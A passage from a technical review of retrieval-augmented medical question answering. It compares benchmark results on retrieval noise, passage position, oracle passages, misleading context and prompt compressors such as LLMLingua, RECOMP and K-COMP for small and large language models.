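| GPT-3.5, MedQA | 68.3 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 51.9 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 55.3 |

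The collapse at 0% is mostly refusals. Llama-3-70B chose "insufficient information" for 93.2% of the BioASQ questions and answered 88% of the rest correctly. In one example, a 22-year-old woman has a first episode of hives. Without documents, the model correctly chose to treat the symptoms, but with five irrelevant documents it declined to answer. In a clinic, a refusal is much safer than a wrong answer, but accuracy scores count them the same.

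A single useful document among five restored most of the lost accuracy on BioASQ. But even with five useful documents, neither model matched its score with no documents on either dataset. The prompt is part of the reason. With five useful documents, GPT-3.5 scored 55.3% on MedQA in this test and 63.0% in the standard one, which had neither the extra option nor the instruction to sort out irrelevant documents first.

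The label "useful" is also generous, because in the library version of the test it means only that the retriever found the document for one of the question's topics. Another printed example describes a 17-year-old gymnast with a body mass index of 15 whose periods have stopped. The likely cause is that undernutrition has shut down the hormonal signals from her brain to her ovaries. One "useful" document was about obesity and menstrual cycles, and another was about thyroid failure. Given these two, the model cited the thyroid document and chose hypothyroidism.

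In another test, GPT-4o rewrote documents to support a wrong answer. Llama-3-70B scored 84.0% on BioASQ with five accurate documents and 68.3% with five falsified ones. It detected 8.3% of the falsified documents.

### Which model sizes gain

Benchmark results conflict on whether larger models gain more from retrieval. Li and Zhu tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on PubMedQA and MedQA. Accuracy rose with size both with and without retrieval, and the gap between the two widened slightly. Ngo and colleagues concluded that the models with the most built-in knowledge, such as GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, benefit least. Both findings can be true, because a larger model has fewer wrong answers for the passages to correct but is probably better at finding the relevant sentence and less easily misled. The first effect should matter more on exam questions, whose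 answers large models often know, and the second on research questions.

Li and Zhu's MRAG-Bench adds little evidence about small medical models. Its PMC-LLaMA scores are within a tenth of a point of those reported by Xiong and colleagues in eight of ten cases, and its Meditron scores are in seven of ten, even though Li and Zhu used eight passages instead of 32, a different retriever and a different prompt. Separate runs would almost never agree so closely, so these scores do not count as independent evidence.

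Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, tested five general models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten question sets, using four retrievers, four libraries and the top five records from each search. Retrieval usually changed scores by only one or two points. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.8% on the multiple-choice sets without retrieval and between 77.3% and 80.9% with it, depending on the library. The lowest score came from a library of patients' questions with doctors' replies. The model's context window holds 128K tokens and five PubMed abstracts take about 1,500, so overflow cannot explain the drop.

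BioASQ, here with written answers, was again the exception. With PubMed as the library, Llama-3.1-8B's ROUGE-L score, which measures shared word sequences, rose from 21.65 to 27.43. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the models' limited ability to use retrieved evidence. Top-5 scores alone cannot establish this, because they don't show whether the retrieved passages lacked the answer or the model failed to use it.

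*A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) found more favourable results. It compared forty configurations on MedQA with a textbook library, all on one consumer graphics card. Retrieval significantly improved accuracy, and medical models used the evidence better than general ones.

### Questions about guidelines

Exam questions poorly represent how clinicians look things up in guidelines. For *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted 63 open questions about HIV, from basic facts to complex patient cases. They gave Llama 3.1-8B and MedGemma-27B excerpts from US, European and World Health Organization guidelines, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 5. Both models' scores for comprehension, reasoning and knowledge recall fell slightly.

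The excerpts often did not contain the answer. Asked which cell types HIV mainly infects, a model replied that the guidelines did not cover this, although it is textbook knowledge. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues then removed the questions for which a model had replied that the information was missing. On the remaining questions, retrieval improved Llama 3.1-8B's answers to exam-style questions and complex cases but worsened its answers to basic questions. Retrieval improved MedGemma-27B's answers to exam-style questions but worsened its answers to basic questions and complex cases.

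This filter relies on what the model wrote, so it removes questions where the search visibly failed and keeps those where the model relied on poor excerpts without comment. The groups were also small even before the removal, with 11 basic questions, 10 exam-style questions and 21 complex cases. The results suggest that the 8-billion-parameter model had more to gain from good excerpts than the stronger one, but the groups are too small to be sure.

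Retrieval helped far more when the document collection was known to contain the answers. In *RAG-X*, Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026) asked 59 questions about 11 guideline documents on preventive care and gave each model the top three passages of up to 1,024 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B answered 35% of the questions correctly without retrieval and 71% with it. Gemma-2-9B rose from 33% to 69%, and Qwen2.5-7B only from 50% to 54%. A model with a 2,048-token window could hold only one full-length passage along with the question.

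The retriever found the answer for 34 of the 59 questions (57.6%), but Llama answered 42 correctly, so at least eight correct answers (14% of all questions) had no support in the passages. Eight is 32% of the 25 questions on which retrieval failed, close to the 35% that the model answered correctly with no passages at all, so these answers probably came from its parametric knowledge.

Sivakumar and colleagues report a much larger figure, 33.9% "lucky guesses", but these cannot all be correct answers. If they were, they and the 49.2% of cases labeled effective use would total 83%, well above the 71% accuracy. The categories depend on whether the search succeeded and whether a grading model judged the answer faithful to the passages, so a wrong answer can also count as a lucky guess. The share of unsupported correct answers is also uncertain because the search counted as successful only if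 software could match the expected answer to the passage, and the software may have missed evidence worded differently.

### Passage length and cutting method

Passages in these benchmarks range from short StatPearls paragraphs to pieces of up to 1,024 tokens in RAG-X. The benchmarks also differ in content, retrievers and questions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of passage length. The closest to a direct test is RAG-X's comparison of three passages with the whole guideline document. Llama-3.1-8B scored 71% with the passages and 54% with the document, and the other two models also did better with the passages. This favours short, selected text over long text, but does not show whether 256-token passages would work better than 1,024-token ones.

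In their best-practice study, Li and Zhu gained little on PubMedQA from overlapping passages or small-piece search. The gains were also small when averaged over three tasks (PubMedQA, a general-knowledge test and extracting names from text). Plain cutting scored 46.7, overlap 47.1 and small-piece search 47.5. Changing the search method made a much larger difference, raising the average from 40.9 with word matching alone to 47.5 with word matching and vector search combined.

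To train a classifier that decides when to search, Li and Zhu checked in the same study whether eight retrieved passages raised the probability that Llama 2 13B assigned to the correct response. The passages raised that probability for only 17.9% of 27,900 questions and other queries, and left it unchanged or lowered it for the rest.

### Mixed causes and familiar questions

Retrieving more passages makes the prompt more likely to contain the answer, but it also fills more of the window and gives the model more irrelevant text to sort through. A change in score can therefore have several causes. PMC-LLaMA's flat scores could come from a full window or from failure to use the text, and GPT-3.5's falling PubMedQA scores reflect both the few abstracts found at lower ranks and the noise around them. To separate these causes, researchers have to choose the passages themselves, as in the oracle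 experiments discussed next, or at least record for every question whether the answer was in the prompt.

Prompts and scoring also differ so much that absolute scores are hard to compare. Without retrieval, Llama-3-70B scores 82.9% on MedQA in MedRGB but 54.1% in MRAG-Bench. This 29-point gap is about three times the most that adding documents lowered the model's score in MedRGB's standard test.

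Ngo and colleagues suspect that MMLU and MedQA questions leaked into the training data of GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, and Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues raise the same concern about MedQA. If a model has memorised the correct answer, retrieved passages can't improve its response but can make it wrong, so retrieval looks worse than it would on new questions. PubMedQA makes retrieval look better than it would in practice, because its questions come from abstracts that are in the library, while a doctor with a new question has no guarantee that the library covers it.

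Even without leakage, exam questions are becoming less useful for testing retrieval. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues report that the best accuracy on US licensing exam questions rose from 38.1% in 2021 to 95.8% in 2025. At 95.8%, retrieved passages would have to correct wrong answers at about 23 times the rate at which they turn right answers wrong to keep accuracy from falling.

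## Experiments that control what the passages contain and where they stand

Experimenters who choose the passages can supply text that contains the answer, control the kind and amount of noise around it, or change that text's position in the prompt while keeping everything else the same. Most of these experiments have tested general-purpose models. The few on small medical models produced scores so low that the scoring method may be partly responsible.

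### Small models given a passage with the answer

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested five general-purpose models: SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Of the 1,000 general-knowledge questions, half came from Natural Questions and asked for single facts, and half came from HotpotQA and required combining facts. The library held 500,000 passages of 100 words each, about 2% of English Wikipedia.

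The four smaller models answered each question with no passages, with passages from an ordinary dense search, and with an oracle passage. For the oracle passage, Pandey looked in the library for a passage that contained the wording of the expected answer and put it first. Such a passage existed for 756 of the questions, and the main results cover only these. Pandey scored the answers by exact match.

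Pandey then split the questions for each model into "known" ones, which the model answered correctly without passages, and "unknown" ones, which it did not. Without retrieval, every model therefore scores 100% on its known questions and 0% on its unknown ones. Passages can only lower the first score and raise the second, so the split separates their harm from their benefit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

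| Model | Unknown, ordinary search | Unknown, oracle passage | Known, ordinary search | Known, oracle passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.2 | 12.8 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 14.6 | 48.8 | 58.4 |

Even with the oracle passage, the 7B model answered only 14.6% of its unknown questions. Ordinary search destroyed 51.2% of its known answers, and the oracle passage destroyed 41.6%. (The 360M row says little about harm, because that model had only 11 known questions.)

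These are the two rates in the formula used earlier for the benchmarks: the share of wrong answers that passages correct and the share of right answers that they spoil. Pandey puts the 7B model's known share at 18.5%, so for ordinary search

change in accuracy = 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = about −3 points

With oracle passages the result is 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6, or +4.2 points.

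The actual loss from ordinary search was probably larger. The 18.5% known share appears to cover all 1,000 questions, while the gains and losses come from the 756 with an oracle passage. The printed percentages and the total of 2,588 oracle failures agree exactly if 86, 125 and 166 of those 756 questions count as known for the three Qwen models. The 7B model's known share would then be 22%, and its net change would be −5 points with ordinary search and +2 with oracle passages.

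Pandey concludes that small models are limited by how they use the text and not by the quality of the search. But on either calculation, the better passages turn a loss into a gain for all three Qwen models, so the search matters too. The search was also weak, because the library covered so little of Wikipedia. Its top five passages contained the answer for 28.2% of the Natural Questions and 20.8% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 57.6% for the top three passages in the guideline test by Sivakumar and colleagues.

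Pandey also concludes that adding text makes models lose answers they already knew, whatever the text's quality. This is based on the 1.5B and 3B models, where the difference between oracle and ordinary passages was not statistically significant. But the differences were 7 and 8 points, close to the 9.6 points that were significant at 7B. With about 86 and 125 known questions, a test could easily miss a difference of that size.

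### Why 14.6% is probably too low

Many of the oracle passages probably contain the right words only by coincidence, since it would be surprising if a 2% sample of Wikipedia answered 75.6% of the questions. For example, one question asks which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, and any passage that mentions Denmark would qualify, even one about football. A model that finds no answer in such a passage is right but is scored as wrong. Pandey acknowledges that some passages may mention the answer only incidentally, and found that dropping the 15% that matched worst changed scores by at most a point. That check would not help much if half of the passages had this problem.

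Exact matching also lowers the scores. Asked when the Eiffel Tower was built, the 3B model replied that construction ran from 1887 to 1889, which was marked wrong because the expected answer was 1889. When Pandey accepted such answers, the 7B model's score rose from 14.6% to about 21%. Exact matching probably also exaggerates how much passages harm known answers, since a passage that leads a model to reply in a full sentence can cause a right answer to be marked wrong.

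Refusals made up 24% of the 7B model's oracle failures. The standard prompt told the models to answer from the context, so the refusals may have come from following that instruction. But the instruction does not explain all the failures. In a pilot with 200 questions, the 3B model scored 12.0% with this prompt, 12.5% with one that allowed it to rely on its own knowledge, and 19.5% with no passages.

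The largest group of failures, 61% at 7B, consisted of answers that had nothing in common with the passage. Pandey takes this as evidence that the models ignored the text, but models that answered from memory because the passage was off topic would also give such answers.

The four smaller models also ran compressed to about 4 bits per parameter, which can reduce quality. Llama-3.1-8B ran at 16 bits and also did worse with retrieval, falling from 24.0% to 16.5–17.5% on 200 questions, depending on the search method. Pandey did not give this model oracle passages.

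Other researchers have found that models this small can gain from retrieval on health questions. In *Pocket RAG* (2026), a test of first-aid guidance on phones, three models with about a billion parameters or fewer all improved with retrieval. Llama3 1B's accuracy roughly doubled from 31%, and Qwen3 0.6B reached 94.5% with the best retrieval setup. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) tested how well models judge whether medical statements are true. Retrieval helped in most cases, but Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B scored unevenly on true and false statements, which suggests that they handled the retrieved text poorly.

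Differences in task and corpus explain part of the disagreement. Recognising a right option or a true statement is easier than producing the exact expected words, and a first-aid library is far more likely to cover a first-aid question than 2% of Wikipedia is to cover a random one. Pandey's results are good evidence that passages can do a lot of harm to small models, but weaker evidence that these models cannot use good text.

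### The right text given to small medical models

Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, avoided the problem of wording. They had nine models answer multiple-choice questions and read off the probability that each model gave to each option's letter. If v_i is the log-probability of option i, then

P(i) = exp(v_i) / sum over all options j of exp(v_j)

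and the option with the highest P is the model's answer. A model cannot lose points for a long sentence or a refusal, because it never writes any text.

Their main test used 2,206 MedMCQA questions that come with a written explanation of the answer. They inserted the explanation alone, the explanation with two irrelevant documents, or three irrelevant documents without the explanation. The table shows percent accuracy for five of the models with the text placed before the question.

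| Model | No text | Explanation | Explanation and two irrelevant | Three irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B, general) | 51.5 | 86.1 | 85.0 | 51.8 |
| PMC-LLaMA (13B, medical) | 38.1 | 32.7 | 31.6 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B, general) | 49.2 | 89.5 | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| Meditron (70B, medical) | 35.5 | 67.7 | 54.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B, general) | 60.5 | 90.0 | 85.8 | 45.7 |

Microsoft's Phi-3.5 has about half as many parameters as Pandey's largest Qwen model, yet it corrected at least 71% of its wrong answers when given the explanation. Having few parameters therefore does not by itself prevent a model from using good text. The test was easy, though, because the explanations are written to justify the answer and often state it outright, whereas a guideline paragraph has to be applied to the patient.

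PMC-LLaMA, by contrast, lost 5 points when it received the explanation. Its 2,048-token window probably did not cause the drop, because MedMCQA questions and explanations are short. On PubMedQA it scored 22.8% without text, 28.8% with the source abstract and 36.6% with three irrelevant documents. A model that drew its answers from the text would not do better with irrelevant documents than with the source abstract. This supports the second explanation for its flat scores with 5 and 20 documents in MedRGB, that it made little use of the documents it received.

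The scoring method may understate what PMC-LLaMA can do, because it also gave a capable 70B model a score worse than guessing. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.0% to the same 20.9% with every kind of text in every position, which probably means that it chose the same letter each time. Ozaki and colleagues used its base version, without instruction tuning.

MedGemma-4B is newer and has plenty of room in its context window. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) gave it 1,000 PubMedQA questions with and without the abstract each question came from. Including the abstract raised its score from 34.5% to 45.8%, but always answering yes would have scored 55.2%. The 27B version did even worse, scoring 31.0% without the abstract and 38.2% with it.

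Some of this may come from how the models express their answers. On MedMCQA, Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared the probabilities of the option letters, as Ozaki and colleagues had done. With this scoring, the 4B model rose from 47.6% to 51.8%, and the 27B model reached 64.5%. Sadanandan and Behzadan did not apply it to the abstracts, so it is unclear how much of MedGemma's difficulty with PubMedQA is a reading problem.

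They also cut the abstracts, which imitates what software may do to a passage that doesn't fit. The table shows the 4B model's accuracy.

| Text supplied | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole abstract | 45.8 |
| Last half | 44.5 |
| Results and conclusions only | 41.9 |
| Five sentences with most words in common with the question | 40.1 |
| No text | 34.5 |
| Middle half | 33.9 |
| Background only | 28.9 |
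| First half | 13.8 |

An abstract usually gives its findings at the end, so the last half is nearly as useful as the whole. The first half describes why and how researchers did the study. Given only this half, the model scored 13.8%, close to the 11.0% it would get by always answering "maybe". If it did answer "maybe", that was sensible, because it had no results to go on.

In their discussion, Sadanandan and Behzadan advise developers to cut retrieved passages from the end, but their results support the opposite for research abstracts. Their description of the conditions and the scores for the background and results sentences both show that the loss came from removing the end.

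### Large models given the source abstract

Large models do much better when given the right text. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (Wang and Chen, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on questions drawn from Cochrane systematic reviews, with yes, no and no evidence as the possible answers. The models answered with no text, with the abstract of the source review, with a random abstract, and with the top three results of a PubMed search that excluded the source review.

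| Text supplied | GPT-4o-mini (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Source abstract | 91.6 | 93.2 |
| Top three PubMed results | 79.9 | 75.2 |
| Random abstract | 58.1 | 65.1 |

To reach these scores, each model must have corrected at least 79% of its wrong answers when given the source abstract. Pandey's 7B model corrected 14.6%, or about 21% with looser scoring. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but such a wide gap is consistent with larger models being better at using good text.

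Both models' scores with the source abstract are probably too high. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers from the same abstracts, so the test partly measures whether one OpenAI model agrees with another. Human reviewers agreed with the generated material 85% of the time, less often than either model did with the abstract in its prompt. When people wrote 75 questions from 25 of the abstracts, GPT-5's accuracy without text was 48.7%, 19 points below its score on the questions GPT-4o wrote.

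The loss of about two points with a random abstract is weak evidence that large models resist noise. Wang and Chen retested GPT-5 only on 500 questions it had already got wrong and extrapolated from those, so they could measure how many wrong answers a passage corrects but not how many right answers it makes wrong. They describe the tests with added text in general as using questions the model had failed, so the same doubt applies to GPT-4o-mini.

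### Moving the same abstract through the prompt

Harder questions may explain the position effect that Xiong and colleagues saw with GPT-3.5. Zhang, Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by moving the source abstract themselves in *A MapReduce Approach to Effectively Utilize Long Context Information* (2024), later published in a journal as *Leveraging long context in retrieval augmented language models for medical question answering* (2025). The paper mainly presents BriefContext, a map-reduce method covered in a later section, but the experiments that motivated the method are also useful on their own.

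For each of 105 PubMedQA questions, Zhang and colleagues placed the source abstract at five positions in a list of 8 or 16 documents. The MedCPT retriever supplied the other documents. The table shows percent accuracy with ordinary prompting.

| Place of the source abstract | GPT-3.5, 8 documents | GPT-3.5, 16 documents | Mixtral, 8 documents | Mixtral, 16 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61.9 | 55.2 | 59.0 | 61.9 |
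| A quarter of the way down | 48.6 | 49.5 | 56.2 | 54.3 |
| Middle | 46.7 | 48.6 | 55.2 | 52.4 |
| Three quarters of the way down | 50.5 | 48.6 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Last | 59.0 | 58.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |

With eight documents, GPT-3.5 answered 65 of 105 questions correctly when the abstract came first and 49 when it was in the middle. The questions and the abstract were the same, so position caused the difference. Mixtral answered 62 and 58 correctly, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The effect depends on the model, and 105 questions are too few to detect a small effect. Even in the worst position, GPT-3.5 did better than the 36% it scores on PubMedQA without passages.

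Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of documents around the same abstract, averaging accuracy over its five positions. Accuracy fell as they added documents for GPT-3.5, Mixtral and the 70B versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Going from 8 to 16 documents lowered it by only 1.3 points for GPT-3.5 and 0.4 for Mixtral. At these lengths, moving the abstract affected GPT-3.5's accuracy far more than doubling the amount of text.

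It is unclear whether the pattern holds for a small window. Prompts with eight documents averaged 3,066 tokens, about 1.5 times the entire window of MedAlpaca or PMC-LLaMA. In the worked example from the first section, a 2,048-token window has room for four abstracts of average length. Only two of the four would be in the middle of the list, and nobody has measured whether a small medical model overlooks an abstract there.

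Position can also mean where the retrieved text appears relative to the question. Ozaki and colleagues compared placing the documents before the question, between the question and the options, and after the options. The table shows MedMCQA accuracy when the prompt contained the explanation and two irrelevant documents.

| Model | Before the question | Between question and options | After the options |
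|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | 85.0 | 85.9 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 88.4 | 87.5 | 75.9 |
| Meditron (70B) | 54.0 | 47.1 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 85.8 | 89.6 | 79.3 |

All four models scored lowest when the text came after the options. Meditron dropped to 34.2%, slightly below its score with no text, so the layout alone removed the benefit of the explanation. With 2,206 questions, chance would explain a difference of only a point or two. PMC-LLaMA stayed near 30% in every layout on this test.

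Confidence, measured as the probability of the chosen option, mostly followed accuracy. When Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly, its average confidence was 67% without text. With the explanation alone, it rose to 84% or 85% in the first two layouts, but only to 77% when the explanation came after the options. PMC-LLaMA's confidence in its correct answers fell from 56% to 33% with the added text, not far above the 25% that equal probabilities for all four options would give.

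Position effects also occur when the text is a single patient's record. In *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), accuracy ranged from 37.6% to 59.5% depending on where the answer appeared in the record.

### Similar, random and false text

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues put the source abstract exactly in the middle of the prompt and varied the type of noise around it. Accuracy was higher when the surrounding passages were random documents from the library than when they were the retriever's other results, which share the question's vocabulary.

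Zhang and colleagues infer that models overlook the middle of a prompt only when the key document resembles its neighbours. Their experiment can't establish this because it always placed the source abstract in the middle. To show that the position effect disappears among random documents, they would also have had to test the abstract in first and last place. Some of the similar abstracts may also have given a different answer to the same question. PubMedQA counts only the source abstract's conclusion as correct, so a model that used all the evidence could lose points for a reasonable answer.

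The finding still matters for clinical search because retrievers select passages that resemble the query. Tests that add random documents, as Wang and Chen's did, probably underestimate the harm from the noise a real search returns.

Irrelevant text can also make a model more confident without making it more accurate. With three irrelevant documents, Phi-3.5's accuracy ranged from 39.4% to 51.8% depending on the layout, compared with 51.5% without any documents. Its average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 51% to at least 80%. This large rise, in Ozaki and colleagues' own data, conflicts with their conclusion that irrelevant documents do little to raise confidence. A system that showed clinicians only high-confidence answers would let many of these errors through.

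False text lowers accuracy the most. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one false sentence after the options of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence either gave made-up evidence for a wrong option or merely asserted that the option was correct. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 47% without the sentence, 20% with the false evidence and 13% with the bare assertion. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was more resistant, but still chose the wrong option 21% of the time with the evidence and 49% with the assertion.

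A bare assertion raised GPT-5.4's choice of the false option by 71 points when it cited an authority but by only 4 when it cited the patient. Retrieved passages usually come from guidelines and journals, so an outdated or wrong one would carry the kind of attribution that influences models most. The experiment is a harsher test than ordinary retrieval because the false sentence came at the end of the prompt, with no correct passage to contradict it.

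With true sentences in the same place, all three models in the study chose the right option more than 88% of the time. The 14B model therefore followed added text too readily, whereas Pandey describes models up to 7B ignoring it. The most likely reason for the difference is that a model has to find the relevant words in a 100-word passage, but not in a sentence that points to an option.

### Which causes the experiments isolate

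None of these experiments tests overflow directly, because the experimenters kept their prompts short enough to fit the context window. The other results are easier to interpret as a result, since lack of room can't explain the drops in accuracy. Sadanandan and Behzadan's shortened abstracts show the harm that cutting text can do, though real overflow can also remove whole passages or the question.

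| Cause of a wrong answer | Clearest controlled test | Evidence from small medical models |
|---|---|---|
| Search misses the answer | Pandey: ordinary search against oracle passages | None |
| Overflow | None | Sadanandan and Behzadan: MedGemma-4B with shortened abstracts |
| Distraction | Pandey: known questions with added passages | Ozaki and colleagues: PMC-LLaMA-13B, overall scores only |
| Position | Zhang and colleagues: one abstract in five places | PMC-LLaMA-13B, for the place relative to the question only |
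| Failure to use good text | Pandey and Wang and Chen: text chosen for its answer | PMC-LLaMA-13B and MedGemma-4B, both with doubtful scoring |

The evidence on distraction in small medical models is incomplete because it consists of overall scores. PMC-LLaMA's accuracy fell from 38.1% to 27.0% with three irrelevant documents, so it lost more right answers than it gained, but the scores don't show how many of each. Pandey's split would show this with only one extra run without passages. A run with the source abstract would show whether a model such as MedGemma-4B fails to use good text or only fails to state its answer in the expected form. A later section describes a check on how faithfully a 4B model follows guideline text chosen for it.

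None of these experiments tested MedAlpaca or Meditron-7B, two of the medical models with the smallest context windows. The results therefore apply to MedAlpaca's collapse with five passages only by analogy with other models.

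## Tests of compressing passages before the model reads them

If extra text makes a small model's answers worse, developers can use a compressor to shorten the retrieved passages before the model reads them. An extractive compressor keeps some words or sentences and deletes the rest, while an abstractive compressor writes a new, shorter text. Either kind could help a small model by making the prompt fit its context window, by removing noise, or both.

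Most of the evidence on medical models comes from Cho and Lee's study, in which MedAlpaca's scores fell sharply with five passages. They built a compressor, K-COMP, and compared it with LLMLingua and RECOMP, two general methods that work very differently.

### Deleting predictable words

*LLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) shortens a prompt by deleting tokens that a small language model can easily predict from the text before them. The measure of predictability is perplexity, which is one divided by the probability the model gives the token. A token with a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2, and a token with a 1% chance has a perplexity of 100. In "severe renal impairment", "impairment" is easy to predict and would probably be deleted, while "renal" would probably stay.

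Jiang and colleagues designed the method for prompts that contain worked examples. The instructions keep 85% of their tokens, the question keeps 90%, and the examples get what remains of the budget:

share of examples kept = (τ × L − 0.85 × L_i − 0.9 × L_q) / L_e

where L is the length of the whole prompt, L_i, L_q and L_e are the lengths of the instructions, the question and the examples, and τ is the share of the prompt that the developer wants to keep.

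Retrieved passages can replace the examples in a prompt. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens of instructions, a 150-token question and eight passages of 195 tokens each, for a total of 1,810 tokens, and the developer wants to keep 30%, or 543. Compressing the instructions and question to 220 tokens leaves 323 for the passages, about a fifth of their original length.

The software ranks the passages by perplexity and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they fill twice the budget for passages, which here means three whole passages. It then goes through those three in segments of 100 tokens and keeps only the tokens whose perplexity is above the segment's threshold. When it evaluates a segment, it takes into account the shortened text before it.

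These steps would keep the three passages with the least predictable wording. Because none of the steps compares a passage with the question, they might drop the one that gives metformin's kidney threshold.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude on arithmetic, reasoning, conversation and summarising, but not on medical questions. They report up to 20-fold compression with little loss. When they cut scientific papers to 176 tokens instead of 345, the BERTScore of the resulting summaries fell only from 90.33 to 89.03, while ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, fell from 32.66 to 24.86. BERTScore may therefore barely change when a text loses specifics.

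The compressor can also be large. Cho and Lee ran LLMLingua with Llama-2-7B, which is more than half the size of MedAlpaca-13B. *Prompt Compression in the Wild* (Kummer, 2026) reports benchmarks for a compressor of this size on a server graphics card and, up to a length of 4K, on an older desktop card, but none on an Apple laptop chip. LLMLingua-2, a successor that chooses tokens with a trained classifier, has versions with 355 million and 110 million parameters, and both ran on all three devices.

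### Summarising with the question in view

In *RECOMP*, Xu, Shi and Choi (2023) trained two compressors that use the question. The extractive one, with 110 million parameters, turns the question and each retrieved sentence into vectors and keeps the sentences whose vectors best match the question's. It learned from examples of which sentence most helped a reader model produce the right output.

The abstractive compressor has 775 million parameters and learned from summaries written by GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise the top five documents for each question, gave the summary to a reader model, and kept it as a training example only if it improved the answer. In a separate text-prediction task, they replaced unhelpful summaries with empty text so that the compressor would learn to return nothing when the documents were no use. Given an empty summary, a reader model answers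 from its parametric knowledge and isn't distracted by the documents.

On general-knowledge questions with a 20-billion-parameter reader, the best compressor kept 5% to 10% of the tokens, and performance fell by up to 10% in relative terms. Text prediction with GPT-2 gave a similar result. Perplexity, where lower is better, was 37.84 without retrieved text, 33.64 with a 15-token summary and 32.90 with one whole 141-token document.

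Xu and colleagues trained the compressors for conciseness and usefulness but not for faithfulness. They later checked the summaries by hand and found them largely faithful to the documents.

### K-COMP's masked medical terms

Cho and Lee suspected that models also use passages poorly because they lack background on the medical terms. K-COMP, a version of Google's Gemma-2B (about two billion parameters), therefore supplies short descriptions of those in the question along with a summary.

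To make the training data, Cho and Lee ran ScispaCy, a program that recognises biomedical terms, on each question and replaced the terms it found with placeholders. They searched the retrieval library for entries titled with those terms and took the first sentence of each entry as the term's description. GPT-4o-mini wrote the target summaries by condensing five retrieved passages into fewer than four sentences about the terms. Cho and Lee withheld the question from GPT-4o-mini because they feared it would write an answer instead of a summary.

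After questions without a recognised term or a matching description were dropped, 9,064 training questions remained from MedQuAD, 20,458 from MASH-QA and 2,284 from BioASQ.

The compressor receives the masked question m and the five passages R. It writes the missing terms E, their descriptions D and finally the summary s. Cho and Lee trained it with the ordinary objective of predicting the next token, which amounts to maximising

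P(E, D, s | m, R) = P(E, D | m, R) × P(s | E, D, m, R)

The design has the model write the summary after the terms and descriptions so that the summary can focus on them. The reader then gets the summary, the descriptions and the full question.

For the doctor's question about metformin, the compressor would receive something like "Can a woman with [term] and an [term] of 27 start [term]?" and would have to work out the missing words from the passages. If most of the passages were about another diabetes drug, it might fill in that drug and summarise the wrong advice. In one example from Cho and Lee's paper, the question is whether any adults should not get the meningococcal vaccine. K-COMP fills in "people" and describes it as "Plurality of persons considered as a whole".

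### How much compression helped MedAlpaca

The table shows MedAlpaca's scores with each compressor and with a single raw passage. The plain summary comes from a Gemma-2B model that Cho and Lee trained only on summaries, without masked terms or descriptions.

| Text given to MedAlpaca | MedQuAD, BERTScore | MedQuAD, UniEval | MASH-QA, BERTScore | MASH-QA, UniEval | BioASQ, BERTScore | BioASQ, UniEval |
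|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One raw passage | 75.05 | 36.89 | 76.95 | 43.41 | 76.86 | 40.06 |
| RECOMP | 82.52 | 39.15 | 78.51 | 34.83 | 78.07 | 30.68 |
| LLMLingua | 83.10 | 44.17 | 80.41 | 48.45 | 81.19 | 42.97 |
| Plain summary | 82.25 | 39.40 | 79.96 | 44.02 | 78.67 | 41.49 |
| K-COMP | 85.75 | 49.39 | 81.95 | 51.76 | 84.88 | 45.47 |

K-COMP had the highest score in every column. It raised BERTScore by 50 to 68 points compared with five raw passages. Keeping only one of the five passages, uncompressed, achieved 84% to 90% of that gain, leaving K-COMP 5 to 11 points ahead.

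LLMLingua came second in every column, which is surprising because its output is barely readable. Cho and Lee also had GPT-4o choose the most relevant and informative of four compressed texts for each question, and it chose LLMLingua's for only 15 of 5,427 questions. If broken text helps MedAlpaca almost as much as a fluent summary, the model probably benefits mostly from a short prompt, perhaps with a few key words from the passages. RECOMP's fluent summaries led to lower UniEval scores than a raw passage on two of the three sets.

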